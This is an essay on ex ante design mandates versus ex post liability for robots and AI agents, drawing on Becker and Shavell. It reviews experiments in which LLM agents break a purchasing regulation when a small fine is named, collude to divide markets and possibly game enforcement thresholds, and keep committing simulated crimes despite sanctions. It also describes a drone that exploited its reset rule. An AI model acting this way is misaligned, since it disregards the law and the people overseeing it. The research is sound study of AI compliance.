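# Ex ante design mandates and ex post deterrence when the acting system cannot be deterred

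## What is being compared, and why does a machine actor matter?

Legal systems control dangerous activities in two main ways. Legislators and regulators can set conditions that a product or business must meet before anyone uses it (*ex ante*), or courts and regulators can make someone pay or go to prison after harm has occurred (*ex post*). Economists analysed the choice between the two on the assumption that the actors were people and companies, who can foresee a penalty and change their behaviour to avoid it. That assumption is a poor fit for delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal with little human supervision).

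Suppose a grocery company runs forty waist-high, wheeled delivery robots on a city's pavements. One evening, with nobody steering it, a robot rounds a corner at full speed, hits a woman and breaks her wrist. What could the law have done about this before the collision, and what can it do afterwards?

Beforehand, a regulator could have tested the robot's design and kept it off the market until it could stop within a metre. This is type certification (called type approval for vehicles in Europe), the official approval of a design, after which anyone may sell or use any unit that follows it. The city could have used licensing, requiring the company to hold a permit to run robots on its pavements and withdrawing it after earlier complaints. Legislators could also have required a mandatory safeguard on every such robot, such as a speed limiter or a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. These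 are all ex ante rules, legal requirements that apply before any harm occurs. An ex ante rule about how a system must be built, or what it must be unable to do, is called a design mandate, a narrower category that includes the speed limiter but not the company's permit.

Afterwards, the woman can sue for damages, a regulator can fine the company, and a prosecutor can charge a manager who knew that the brakes were failing and sent the robot out anyway. These are all forms of ex post liability, which is payment or punishment imposed on a person or company after harm has occurred. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, treats liability and safety regulation as two means of controlling accident risk. This common purpose makes it possible to compare them.

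Whether the woman wins damages depends on which liability rule the court applies. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines strict liability as a rule under which whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

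A hypothetical example shows how strict liability and negligence differ. Suppose a better sensor costs £50 per robot per year and cuts the yearly chance of a £100,000 injury from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. Expected harm falls from £200 to £100, so the sensor is worth buying. Under strict liability the company buys it, because £50 plus £100 in expected damages is less than £200. Under negligence the company also buys it, provided the courts treat the sensor as reasonable care, because it then pays only the £50 and owes nothing for accidents. The remaining £100 of expected harm falls on pedestrians. A robot that brings in £120 a year is therefore profitable to run under negligence, although its full cost to everyone is £150. Shavell shows more generally that if courts set the standard correctly, both rules lead to the right amount of care, but negligence leads to too much of the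 activity.

### Deterrence as a calculation

Damages compensate the woman with the broken wrist. They may also protect the next pedestrian, if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. This effect is called deterrence, which means preventing conduct by making its expected penalty outweigh its expected gain in the eyes of whoever chooses it.

The standard account is that of the economist Gary Becker. A person offends, according to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, if the expected utility of the offence (the worth of each possible outcome to that person, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time and resources. Write *Y* for what the offence brings in, *p* for the probability of conviction and *f* for the punishment, converted into money. The expected utility is then

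*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is money, and the expression simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* counts only the gain over the best lawful alternative, the offence becomes unprofitable once *pf*, the probability of punishment times its size, exceeds *Y*.

Suppose the grocery company saves £20,000 a year by skipping brake checks that the regulations require. The fine is £100,000, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected penalty is £10,000, so skipping the checks pays. If inspectors caught three in ten, the expected penalty would be £30,000 and doing the checks would be cheaper. Legislators could also raise the expected penalty to £30,000 by tripling the fine and keeping the detection rate at one in ten.

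The two remedies deter equally only if the person is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that a higher chance of conviction deters people who like risk more than a proportionally higher punishment does, and that the reverse is true for people who dislike risk. In the estimates he had for seven serious crimes in the United States, the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, but this may not be true of a grocery company's legal department.

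Becker noted that none of this requires perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, but the actor must have at least a rough idea of the penalty, mind it, and be able to act differently. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already listed the ways in which these conditions can fail in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Punishment is useless, he wrote, where nobody has told the person about it or where the legislator introduces it only after the act. It is useless in extreme infancy and in insanity, when even a known threat has no influence on conduct. It is also useless when somebody else pushes the person's hand, or when the person does not know they are about to commit the act.

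### Where a machine breaks the chain

A robot in the offender's place would not necessarily be ignorant of the law. Some robots and most AI agents run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, including statutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) grants that such a model may know plenty of law, but objects that nothing tells it on whose authority it is acting or which terms bind the task in hand. Bentham's last case is a bigger problem for the robot on the corner. If its cameras registered the woman as a shadow, no penalty for hitting pedestrians could have affected what it did.

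The more basic problem is that a machine does not mind the penalty. Becker's *f* is the loss that a punishment imposes on the offender. For a fine, this is the amount paid, and for a prison term, it is lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. A robot has no earnings to lose and places no value on freedom, so *f* is zero, and the expected penalty would be zero even if inspectors caught every violation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that AI agents do not value money or liberty by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them, and that reputational damage has a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that sanctions work by affecting the body, assets or feelings of the person punished. An AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense.

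A robot's conduct can change, but usually because an engineer has changed the software. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out in *Remedies for Robots* that a judge's order has no effect on a robot until someone turns it into code, and penalties can deter a robot only to the extent that its algorithm counts them against an action. They describe engineers who were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone began to leave the circle on purpose. A person might have taken being switched off as a rebuke, but the drone's algorithm had correctly learned that, from near the edge, the surest way to the centre was to leave the circle and be carried back.

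The drone did respond to consequences, though not to the one its engineers would have considered a penalty, so "machines cannot be deterred" is too broad a claim. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that AI agents feel no fear or pain, and answers that an agent is defined by being goal-oriented, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. Saying what an AI "wants" then only describes that behaviour. On this view a penalty would not have to hurt, but it would have to get in the way of the goal, and the system would have to take that into account when choosing what to do. Whether existing systems do so has to be tested by experiment. In one simulated town where every agent ran on the same company's model, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctions did not change the punished agents'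 behaviour.

Becker's condition can apply directly to the people behind the robot. The robot is only the proximate actor, the person or system whose action directly causes the harm. A developer built it, a deployer (here the grocery company) put it into service, and a user gave it the errand. The company can read the regulations, wants to avoid fines, and can quickly lower the robots' top speed.

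Courts already penalize people for harm they did not directly cause. They make contractors pay for accidents caused by their subcontractors, and firms for those caused by their employees. Shavell calls this vicarious liability and explains it by control. An employer, for example, can require training, buy a safer truck or keep a worker away from the dangerous job.

People's control over machines is looser. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that the responsible person cannot supervise each act of a system that works at machine speed. The company's manager could not intervene in the half-second before the collision, but had chosen the speed setting and the route weeks earlier. A penalty aimed at people has to work by influencing choices like those, and even then it may not work. Lemley and Casey warn that developers cannot always determine what a complex system will do, that designers and operators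 often share control in ways that make blame hard to divide, and that an owner may have done nothing wrong. A firm also has less to fear from a lawsuit if it could not pay for the harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

### Gates and later fines

The distinction between ex ante rules and ex post liability does not match neatly with the distinction between prevention and deterrence. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts legal methods by the type of sanction, who takes action and the stage at which they take it. The stage matters most here. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) separates three stages. The authorities can step in before an act, as when they refuse permission to operate a nuclear power plant. They can step in after the act, whether or not it has caused harm, as when they fine a hotel for operating without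 the sprinklers that safety rules require. Or they can step in only after harm has occurred, such as a fire at the hotel.

The sprinkler rule is ex ante by any ordinary definition because it applies before anyone is harmed. But the hotel can still open without sprinklers. The owner weighs the price of the pipes against the fine and the chance of an inspection, so Shavell classes the rule as deterring the act through the threat of a sanction, whereas refusing the nuclear permit prevents it. A restaurant that may not open until it passes an inspection is in the same position as the nuclear plant. Such rules can be called gated rules, meaning ex ante rules under which an activity cannot lawfully begin until an authority has agreed.

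If legislators require speed limiters and leave enforcement to later fines, a manufacturer tempted to omit them makes the same calculation as the grocery company did over its brake checks. If the regulator has to examine the design before the first sale, the manufacturer needs its approval to sell. Requiring approval still relies on some deterrence, because a company can break the law and sell without it. Only a physical barrier removes the need for deterrence altogether, such as the locked doors of a power plant or, in another of Shavell's examples, a fence around a reservoir to keep polluters out. But the chance of detection, Becker's *p*, is likely to be higher for a missing permit than for a missing limiter, because robots on the pavement are in plain view and a limiter is hidden inside the casing.

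A design mandate therefore acts on both the robot and the manufacturer. The limiter constrains the robot whether or not penalties can deter it, but unless there is a gate, the legal duty to fit the limiter works only if the fine deters the manufacturer.

### Animals and young children

Courts and legislators have long dealt with creatures that cause harm and that legal threats do not deter. Bentham exempted small children from punishment because "the prospect of evils so distant" as legal penalties has no influence on them, though he did not claim that they learn nothing from being told off. A dog can also learn from an immediate scolding, but the threat of a legal penalty will not keep it in its garden.

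When an actor cannot be deterred, the law has usually left it unpunished and held whoever is in charge of it responsible. Under the German Civil Code (BGB), a child under seven is not responsible for damage they cause to another person. Another section, in the English text that LawEuro publishes, makes the person with the legal duty to supervise a minor liable for damage the minor unlawfully causes, unless they supervised properly or proper supervision would not have prevented the damage. This is close to negligence, since care is a defence.

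The English rule is stricter for dangerous animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, any keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the damage it does, subject to exceptions elsewhere in the Act. Keepers of other animals are liable only if the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe, and the danger came from characteristics unusual in its species.

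A delivery robot is like the dog and the toddler in that the threat of a fine or a prison term does not affect what it does next, but someone nearby can restrain it. Unlike the dog, the robot has a developer as well as a keeper. The developer's engineers chose its top speed and braking distance, and they built the same choices into every robot of that model. A court can therefore hold the developer liable after harm occurs, or a regulator can approach the developer before the first sale.

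## Can an AI system be deterred by a penalty?

Courts would have less need to pursue developers and keepers if a penalty could change what the machine itself does. Lemley and Casey pointed out that this requires software that counts the penalty against an action. Software can come to do this through several mechanisms, and experiments on AI agents have given conflicting results partly because they tested different mechanisms.

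### From the penalty to the machine

Engineers can build a penalty into an AI system's training. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which software scores what the system does and adjusts its internal settings so that high-scoring conduct becomes more common. Suppose the developer of the delivery robot trains it in a simulator, giving it one point for each minute it saves and taking away 500 points when it hits a pedestrian. A shortcut through a crowd saves three minutes and causes a collision once in a hundred trips. The shortcut therefore gains three points per trip but loses an average of five, so training steers the robot away from it. This is the same calculation as Becker's, except that the developer sets the penalty and nobody has broken a law. After training, the robot avoids crowds whether or not the city fines anyone, and doubling the city's fine doesn't change the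 robot's behavior until an engineer retrains it.

A system can also read about a penalty while it is working. A language model acts on a prompt, the text its operator and user give it, which can include instructions, documents and a record of earlier steps. If the prompt mentions a fine of $2,400, the model may act differently without any change to its internal settings. How it reacts depends on what training has taught it to do with such sentences. Reading about a fine in the prompt is the closest parallel to a person reading a statute, because a new fine can change the model's conduct on the day someone adds it.

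An authority can also impose a sanction after a violation, for instance by taking money from the agent's account, suspending it or switching it off. A fine can affect the agent's later decisions in only two ways. A record of it can enter the agent's memory and inform its next decision, or engineers can use the record to retrain the model, which makes the fine a penalty in training. If neither happens, the agent begins its next task unchanged. Suspension stops the conduct while it lasts, but it does so in the same way as a locked door, and Shavell would class both as prevention.

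### A machine that counts sanctions as costs

*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) bases a legal proposal on the idea that a machine could weigh sanctions. Its example is an advanced trading agent that manipulates a market on its own, despite its designer's best efforts. The agent lacks the properties that criminal responsibility requires, and there may be no human whom a court could legitimately punish either. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest setting blame aside and deterring AI through a system separate from criminal law, modelled on the economic theory of crime. That theory assumes a *homo economicus*, who weighs every gain and loss. Real people fit this description only roughly, but Nerantzi and Sartor think a machine can fit it closely, and they call such a machine a *machina economica*. Blaming it would be meaningless, but sanctions could deter it because it would count them as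 losses.

A trading agent, for example, has probably been told by its designers to make money, so a fine deducted from its trading profits reduces what it pursues. If the bank's legal department pays the fine from another account, the agent's profits don't change and it may never learn of the fine. Somebody therefore has to connect the penalty to the agent's goal, which suggests that this form of deterrence may itself be a design mandate.

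One way to test whether a penalty deters an AI system is to change the penalty after the system is in service and see whether its conduct changes. A robot with a speed limiter will keep to walking pace whatever the fine for speeding, and a robot that learned in training to avoid crowds will keep avoiding them, because neither uses the current fine to decide how to act. A true *machina economica* would trade differently on the day the legislature doubled the penalty, without new software, which is deterrence in Becker's sense. But a law requiring developers to build such trading agents would be a design mandate, and developers would need a reason to obey it. The proposal is therefore best understood as deterrence that depends on a design mandate.

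There may be little reason to build an AI agent that responds to fines. If engineers can make an agent count fines, they can often make it refuse the prohibited act, and a refusal does not depend on the fine being high enough. They can also change its conduct through training that involves no sanction. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which training an open model on documents about how it should behave cut one measure of misconduct from 54% to 7%. An agent that compares its gain with the expected penalty, *pf*, can also reduce that penalty either by obeying or by making its violations harder to detect, which lowers *p*.

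Refusal works when a programmer can list the forbidden actions. Manipulation is hard to list, because each order that a manipulator places may look lawful on its own. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who favour blocking, accept that a filter can refuse a listed action but cannot determine what a permitted message means to the agent that reads it. They see a continuing use for deterrence where nobody can refuse an action in advance. The case for the *machina economica* is strongest here, although someone would still have to detect the manipulation afterwards.

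### Convicting the machine

Nerantzi and Sartor keep their scheme outside criminal law. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether a court could convict an AI system directly. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

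In that case there were people to prosecute, such as those who supplied the bitcoin. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, where no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. They imagine an open-source program, written by volunteers around the world, that buys supplies for college dormitories and learns to buy drugs in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

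Abbott and Sarch think a legal system could overcome the objection that punishing a machine makes no sense because it has no guilty mind. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds in the ordinary sense either, sometimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company. Some offences require no guilty mind at all. A court might also treat the way an AI system processes information as a counterpart to intention. If the objection can be overcome, punishment could deter similar harm in future and express society's condemnation of what happened.

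It is less clear who punishing an AI system would deter. Abbott and Sarch mention censure, deactivation and reprogramming, as well as measures that fall on the people or companies behind the system. Deactivation deprives an owner of a valuable product, which gives other owners and developers a reason to take care. Reprogramming alters the machine in the way a repair would. Neither deactivation nor reprogramming requires the machine to weigh a penalty.

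Abbott and Sarch weigh these benefits against several costs. Convicting software could confuse the concepts criminal law relies on and weaken the message sent by convicting someone. The punishment could also harm innocent people connected with the system. Another concern is "rights creep", in which a legal system that treats machines as defendants comes under pressure to give them a defendant's other rights. Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent but that the punishment is not justified. In their view, modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

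That conclusion would be weaker if AI systems themselves responded to sanctions, because punishing people would then provide only part of the possible deterrence. Experiments can test whether AI systems respond in this way.

### Telling an agent about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the stated fine without changing the software. They set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant, told each to look for good value, and asked it to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, but had no certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week. The prompt included a note from the legal department describing a state environmental regulation that covered purchases above $1,000.

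Obeying the regulation therefore cost $2,400 more. The note either left out enforcement or described one of three combinations of fine and risk. With a small fine of $2,400, detection was "unlikely but possible". With a medium fine of $4,800 it was "possible", and with a large fine of $7,200 it was "likely". For their own analysis the researchers gave these phrases probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, so that the expected fines were:

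- small: 0.2 × $2,400 = $480
- medium: 0.5 × $4,800 = $2,400
- large: 0.8 × $7,200 = $5,760

An agent that cared only about money would gain $1,920 by breaking the rule under the small fine, break even under the medium one and lose $3,360 under the large one. It would also break the rule if the note mentioned no fine.

When the note said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention fines, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Google's Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance rose to 86% under the medium fine and 100% under the large one. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, stayed at 100% throughout.

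Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini. When the centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of a service. Some models also seem to treat a small fine, when one is named, as the price of doing what is prohibited.

The effect of a fine also depended on how the note described the rule. The table gives the simple average of the twelve models' compliance rates, calculated from Okamoto and colleagues' published figures.

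| How the note describes the rule | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| As a regulation that exists | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| As optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

When the note called compliance optional, compliance rose with each increase in the fine, as deterrence theory predicts. When the note commanded compliance, it was almost complete without a fine. Adding a small fine reduced compliance, while a large one returned it to about its original level.

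The models behind these averages differ greatly. Some react to the size of a fine, but another part of the experiment is evidence against treating them as examples of the *machina economica*. The researchers added a policy from the company's board telling the assistant to minimise costs and to ignore a fine if the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, the expected fine was well above that extra cost, so an assistant that did the sum would have bought certified toner. Gemini, Gemma, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 bought it in between 0% and 4% of trials. They seem to have responded to the board's emphasis on cost rather than to the calculation it had asked for.

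Changes in wording had effects that no calculation explains. When the researchers called the medium penalty a "charge" instead of a "fine", Gemini's compliance fell from 64% to 28%. With no fine in the prompt, average compliance was 94% for a passage about local groups criticising companies that lacked certified suppliers, compared with 69% for the state regulation. Other results are easier to reconcile with deterrence. Under the small fine, news that auditors had just fined the company's Austin office raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. An agent might reasonably raise its estimate of the chance of being caught after this news, although it concerned only one audit.

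When the employee added that a delivery time of seven or eight days was too long, compliance under the small fine fell to 9% or less in every model. The researchers then told the assistants to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asked, and only Qwen returned to 100%. With the deadline, obeying the regulation meant failing at the task, and a fine of a few thousand dollars did not make the task less urgent.

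The assistants mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations, usually acknowledging that it weighed against the cheaper supplier before recommending that supplier anyway. Each individual percentage comes from at most 25 trials and has a margin of about ten points either way, but a fall from 100% to 34% is much too large to be chance. A more important limit is that nobody collected a fine. The assistants lost nothing and kept no memory of their recommendations, so the experiment shows how models react to information about a penalty but doesn't show what they do after paying one.

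### Newer models and fines that cost money

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the fines did cost the agent something. Fifteen models each ran a simulated import-export shop with $80,000 of starting capital. They needed approval to enter certain markets, and the simulation fined them for trading without it. The models were newer and mostly stronger than those in the purchasing experiment.

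Over ten runs each, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received no fines, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged less than $100 in fines per run. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital. It kept breaking the rules while the fines, roughly $2,300 per violation, depleted its funds.

Pan and colleagues did not show that better models are easier to deter. They ran no version without fines, so Claude Fable 5 might have obtained its approvals anyway, just as most of the cheaper purchasing assistants obeyed a command that carried no penalty. The weak models may have broken the law without choosing to, because an agent had to work out which approvals it needed and apply early enough to receive them. A fine cannot deter a shopkeeper who does not realise that a permit is missing, which is Bentham's case of the person who does not know that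 they are about to commit the act.

### Sanctions that stopped collusion

Testing the effect of sanctions requires comparing similar agents with and without them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm and decided every round how much of the same two goods to produce. The price of each good fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. If each firm left one good to the other, both could face less competition and earn more. Earlier research had found that language models drift into this kind of market division without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

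The experiment consisted of 90 games under each of three regimes, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both against themselves and against one another. Collusion grades were based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with what independent profit-seeking firms would choose. With no rules, 50% of games reached the most severe grade. A written prohibition in the prompt reduced this only to 44.4%, and it made GPT-5 Mini's average grade worse. Enforced sanctions reduced the share of games at the most severe grade to 5.6%, or five out of 90.

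Under the enforced regime, software checked the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a persistent offender. Each round, the agents read a notice giving their current status, the penalties they faced and how to return to good standing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as

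*pS* ≥ π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>.

Here *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers enforcement, and *S* is the loss the firm can then expect from fines and suspension. The right-hand side is the profit per round from colluding, π<sub>C</sub>, minus the profit from competing, π<sub>N</sub>. This is Becker's condition applied to a profit-seeking firm. At the top rate, the fine takes all of a round's profit, so the firm gains nothing from colluding in a round where the software imposes that fine.

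The threat alone did not stop the agents from breaking the rules. The software took action in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per game. Much of the improvement must therefore have come after agents had received a warning or a fine. The agents were more like a driver who slows down after two speeding tickets than one who never speeds for fear of a ticket.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the sanctions came with a running commentary that told agents what they had done wrong and how to correct it. Agents may have responded partly to these instructions rather than to the fines, and no games tested the commentary without the fines. Second, the software triggered sanctions using the same kinds of figures that the researchers used to grade collusion, so agents could have improved their grades by staying just under the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov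 and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this sort of gaming. They also suggest, but did not test, retraining models on records of violations and sanctions, which would turn sanctions imposed after the fact into penalties during training.

### Sanctions that one agent ignored

Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the opposite in a simulated town where ten agents lived for two or three simulated days at a time. Each agent had a character profile and 39 possible actions, including four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In one version, the software blocked all four. In others, it allowed them, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

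Over five runs of each version, the town had 191 crimes with no enforcement. With sanctions, it had 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when a complete log proved every valid report. With blocking, it had none, and the software refused 37 attempts.

The count was zero because the software refuses every listed action. It is little evidence about harms outside the list, such as insults or deception by permitted means, which the researchers did not measure. In one run of an earlier trial that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a block has to cover substitutes as well.

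The sanctions had not been tested much, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and few did. The researchers therefore repeated the two sanction versions and let agents report from anywhere. There was now about one report for every three crimes, and agents received 57 sanctions in total. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of them and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

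Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its stated reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The sanction therefore gave it more of what it was pursuing, much as the engineers had helped their drone by carrying it back to the circle.

The expected penalty was also smaller than the gain from the crime. An intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, the town's measure of standing, and an offender lost 210 points for a proven report. With one crime in three reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. When proof depended on witnesses, it was about 34. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that crime still brought a net gain in both versions, as Becker's account would predict. With certain proof, the expected penalty would have exceeded the gain if more than about 38% of crimes had been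 reported.

Changing the balance of gains and penalties might not have stopped Anchor, however. In some runs the researchers removed the advantages that Influence brought, which took away most of the reason to commit crimes for gain. Without those advantages, crime was lower in three of the six pairs of runs and higher in the other three. Anchor seems to have followed its profile regardless of what the points were worth.

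The other nine agents behaved differently, though the totals don't show it. In the first comparison, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 under sanctions with proof by witnesses and nine under sanctions with certain proof. In the second, they committed 28 with proof by witnesses and 11 with certain proof. They received only three sanctions in total there, so the experience of punishment can hardly explain the difference. Their prompts stated in advance either that a reported crime "may be proven" or that it was always proven, which may have restrained them. The counts are small, the runs varied widely, and the researchers did no significance tests.

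The experiment is also narrow because every agent ran on one version of xAI's Grok and almost all the sanctions fell on a single character whose role was to cause trouble. The researchers picked Grok because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier study. They also have an interest in the result, since they designed the system that did the blocking. To limit the effect of that interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

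### Punishment by other agents

In another experiment, Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had agents face one another rather than a regulator in a public-goods game, a standard test of cooperation. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, which returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In the version with punishment, a player can afterwards spend one token to take three from another player.

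The option to punish raises human players' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered AI players' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. At several model sizes, the players who contributed more also received more punishment, so even a player who responded perfectly to the penalties would have learned to contribute less.

Teo tested only Qwen 2.5, a family of models that is old and small by 2026 standards. The largest version aimed its punishment at low contributors, but contributions still did not rise. The program that read the players' answers also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not parse the answer, so it may have missed some punishments.

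### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that a penalty seems to work better when it reduces whatever the prompt has told the agent to pursue, as one would expect from Nerantzi and Sartor's argument. The firms in the collusion experiment were trying to make profits, and the fines reduced those profits. Anchor was trying to cause conflict, and a sanction created some. The purchasing assistant with an urgent order had to get toner quickly, but the fine only took money.

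Detection and the severity of punishment also mattered. Software inspected the firms automatically and could take all of a round's profit, whereas in the town about two-thirds of crimes went unreported and the penalties for the rest were too small to compensate. *Law in Silico* (2025), one of several related experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, found that raising the perceived severity of punishment reduced simulated crime in single decisions. The purchasing assistants also complied more often as the fine rose from small to large. These results partly support Becker's theory, but the board-policy result shows that an agent can respond to larger fines in one setting and ignore fines of the same size in another.

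The effects of written rules are harder to reconcile. A bare command secured 98% compliance from the purchasing assistants, yet the written ban hardly affected collusion. The tasks were very different. The purchasing regulation clearly allowed two of the five suppliers and prohibited the other three, and the assistant chose once. A firm dividing a market never reaches a point where it must openly break the rule. It makes a little more of one good and a little less of the other, sees its profits rise, and continues. A fine adds little and can do harm when the rule is clear and the model already obeys it, but enforcement may add more when the rule is vague and breaking it raises profits a little each round.

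More capable agents may not respond better to penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe public-goods experiments in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often kept free-riding and avoided joining a group that punished free-riders. Some models without reasoning training joined and cooperated. Staying out makes sense for an agent that counts sanctions as losses, and agents able to move their business elsewhere could avoid a regulator in the same way.

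Some AI models respond to the prospect of a fine, and the collusion experiment suggests that repeated fines can change an agent's conduct while it is running. But the response depends on choices made by the developer and the deployer. The developer trains the model. The deployer picks it, gives it a goal, decides whether fines come out of its budget, and can undo its caution with one sentence about cutting costs. They can also decide what it knows about the law. Bentham thought punishment useless if nobody had told the offender about it, but Okamoto and colleagues recommend that companies leave figures about the penalty out of the prompt for models like Gemini 3 Flash.

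## When does economic theory favour rules in advance over liability after harm?

If penalties have to work mainly through developers and deployers, legislators can either let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm, or require some precautions in advance. The usual starting point for deciding which approach works better is Shavell's 1984 comparison, which is based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

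Whoever decides how much to spend on safety needs to know how large the danger is and what it would cost to reduce. Under liability the injurer decides, and the injurer often knows more than a regulator. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his back garden and hits his neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that tree. But a health agency may know more than a factory owner about whether a chemical causes cancer. And everyone knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, so a general rule against it loses little compared with leaving the decision to drivers.

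The next two considerations weaken liability. If a dam collapses, its owner can lose no more than its assets, even if the damage is fifty times as large. This is the judgment-proof problem. Whoever caused the harm may also never be sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm (a man's lung cancer could come from his workplace, from X-rays or from neither), it may take decades to appear, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing.

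Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check people who never cause one. Shavell puts the legal costs of an average accident at about $200, assuming that most claims settle. If three parties in ten thousand cause an accident, the legal costs average six cents per party. (He prints 18 cents, which seems to be a slip.) Inspecting each party for that little would be hard, although an agency can save money by inspecting at random. Liability's cost advantage matters less for the most advanced AI systems, where a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect and each accident could be very expensive.

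Shavell thinks that actual law roughly follows this pattern. Legislators leave harm from falling trees to the courts but regulate explosives, milk and toxic waste. He offers this reading tentatively and grants that interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

### Shavell's model

The 1983 paper turns the first three considerations into a model and leaves administrative cost out. A party spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm *h*, which differs from party to party. Ideally, each party would choose the *x* that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

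*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Strict liability would make every party do this if all victims sued and all injurers could pay. Now let *q* be the chance that a victim sues and *y* the party's assets. The party then minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. A party that would cause $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance of suit therefore behaves as if the harm were $30,000.

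The regulator knows how harm varies across the group but can't tell which party is which, so it sets one standard for everybody. The best single standard requires the care that would be right for a party of average dangerousness. Safer parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little. Shavell assumes that nobody may operate without meeting the standard, which makes the standard a gated rule.

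Both methods therefore produce errors, but regulation errs less than liability when *q* or *y* is low enough, or when the parties are so alike that one standard suits them all.

In Shavell's numerical example, the chance of an accident after spending *x* dollars on care is *p*(*x*) = *e*<sup>−0.1*x*</sup>, so every extra $10 of care cuts it by about 63%. Harm, *h*, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal spending is 10 × ln(0.1*h*), which runs from $69.08 for the safest party to $92.10 for the most dangerous. Average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is 10 × ln(5,500), or $86.12.

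The table shows the average cost of care plus expected harm per party, calculated from Shavell's formulas. This average would be $94.62 if every party took ideal care.

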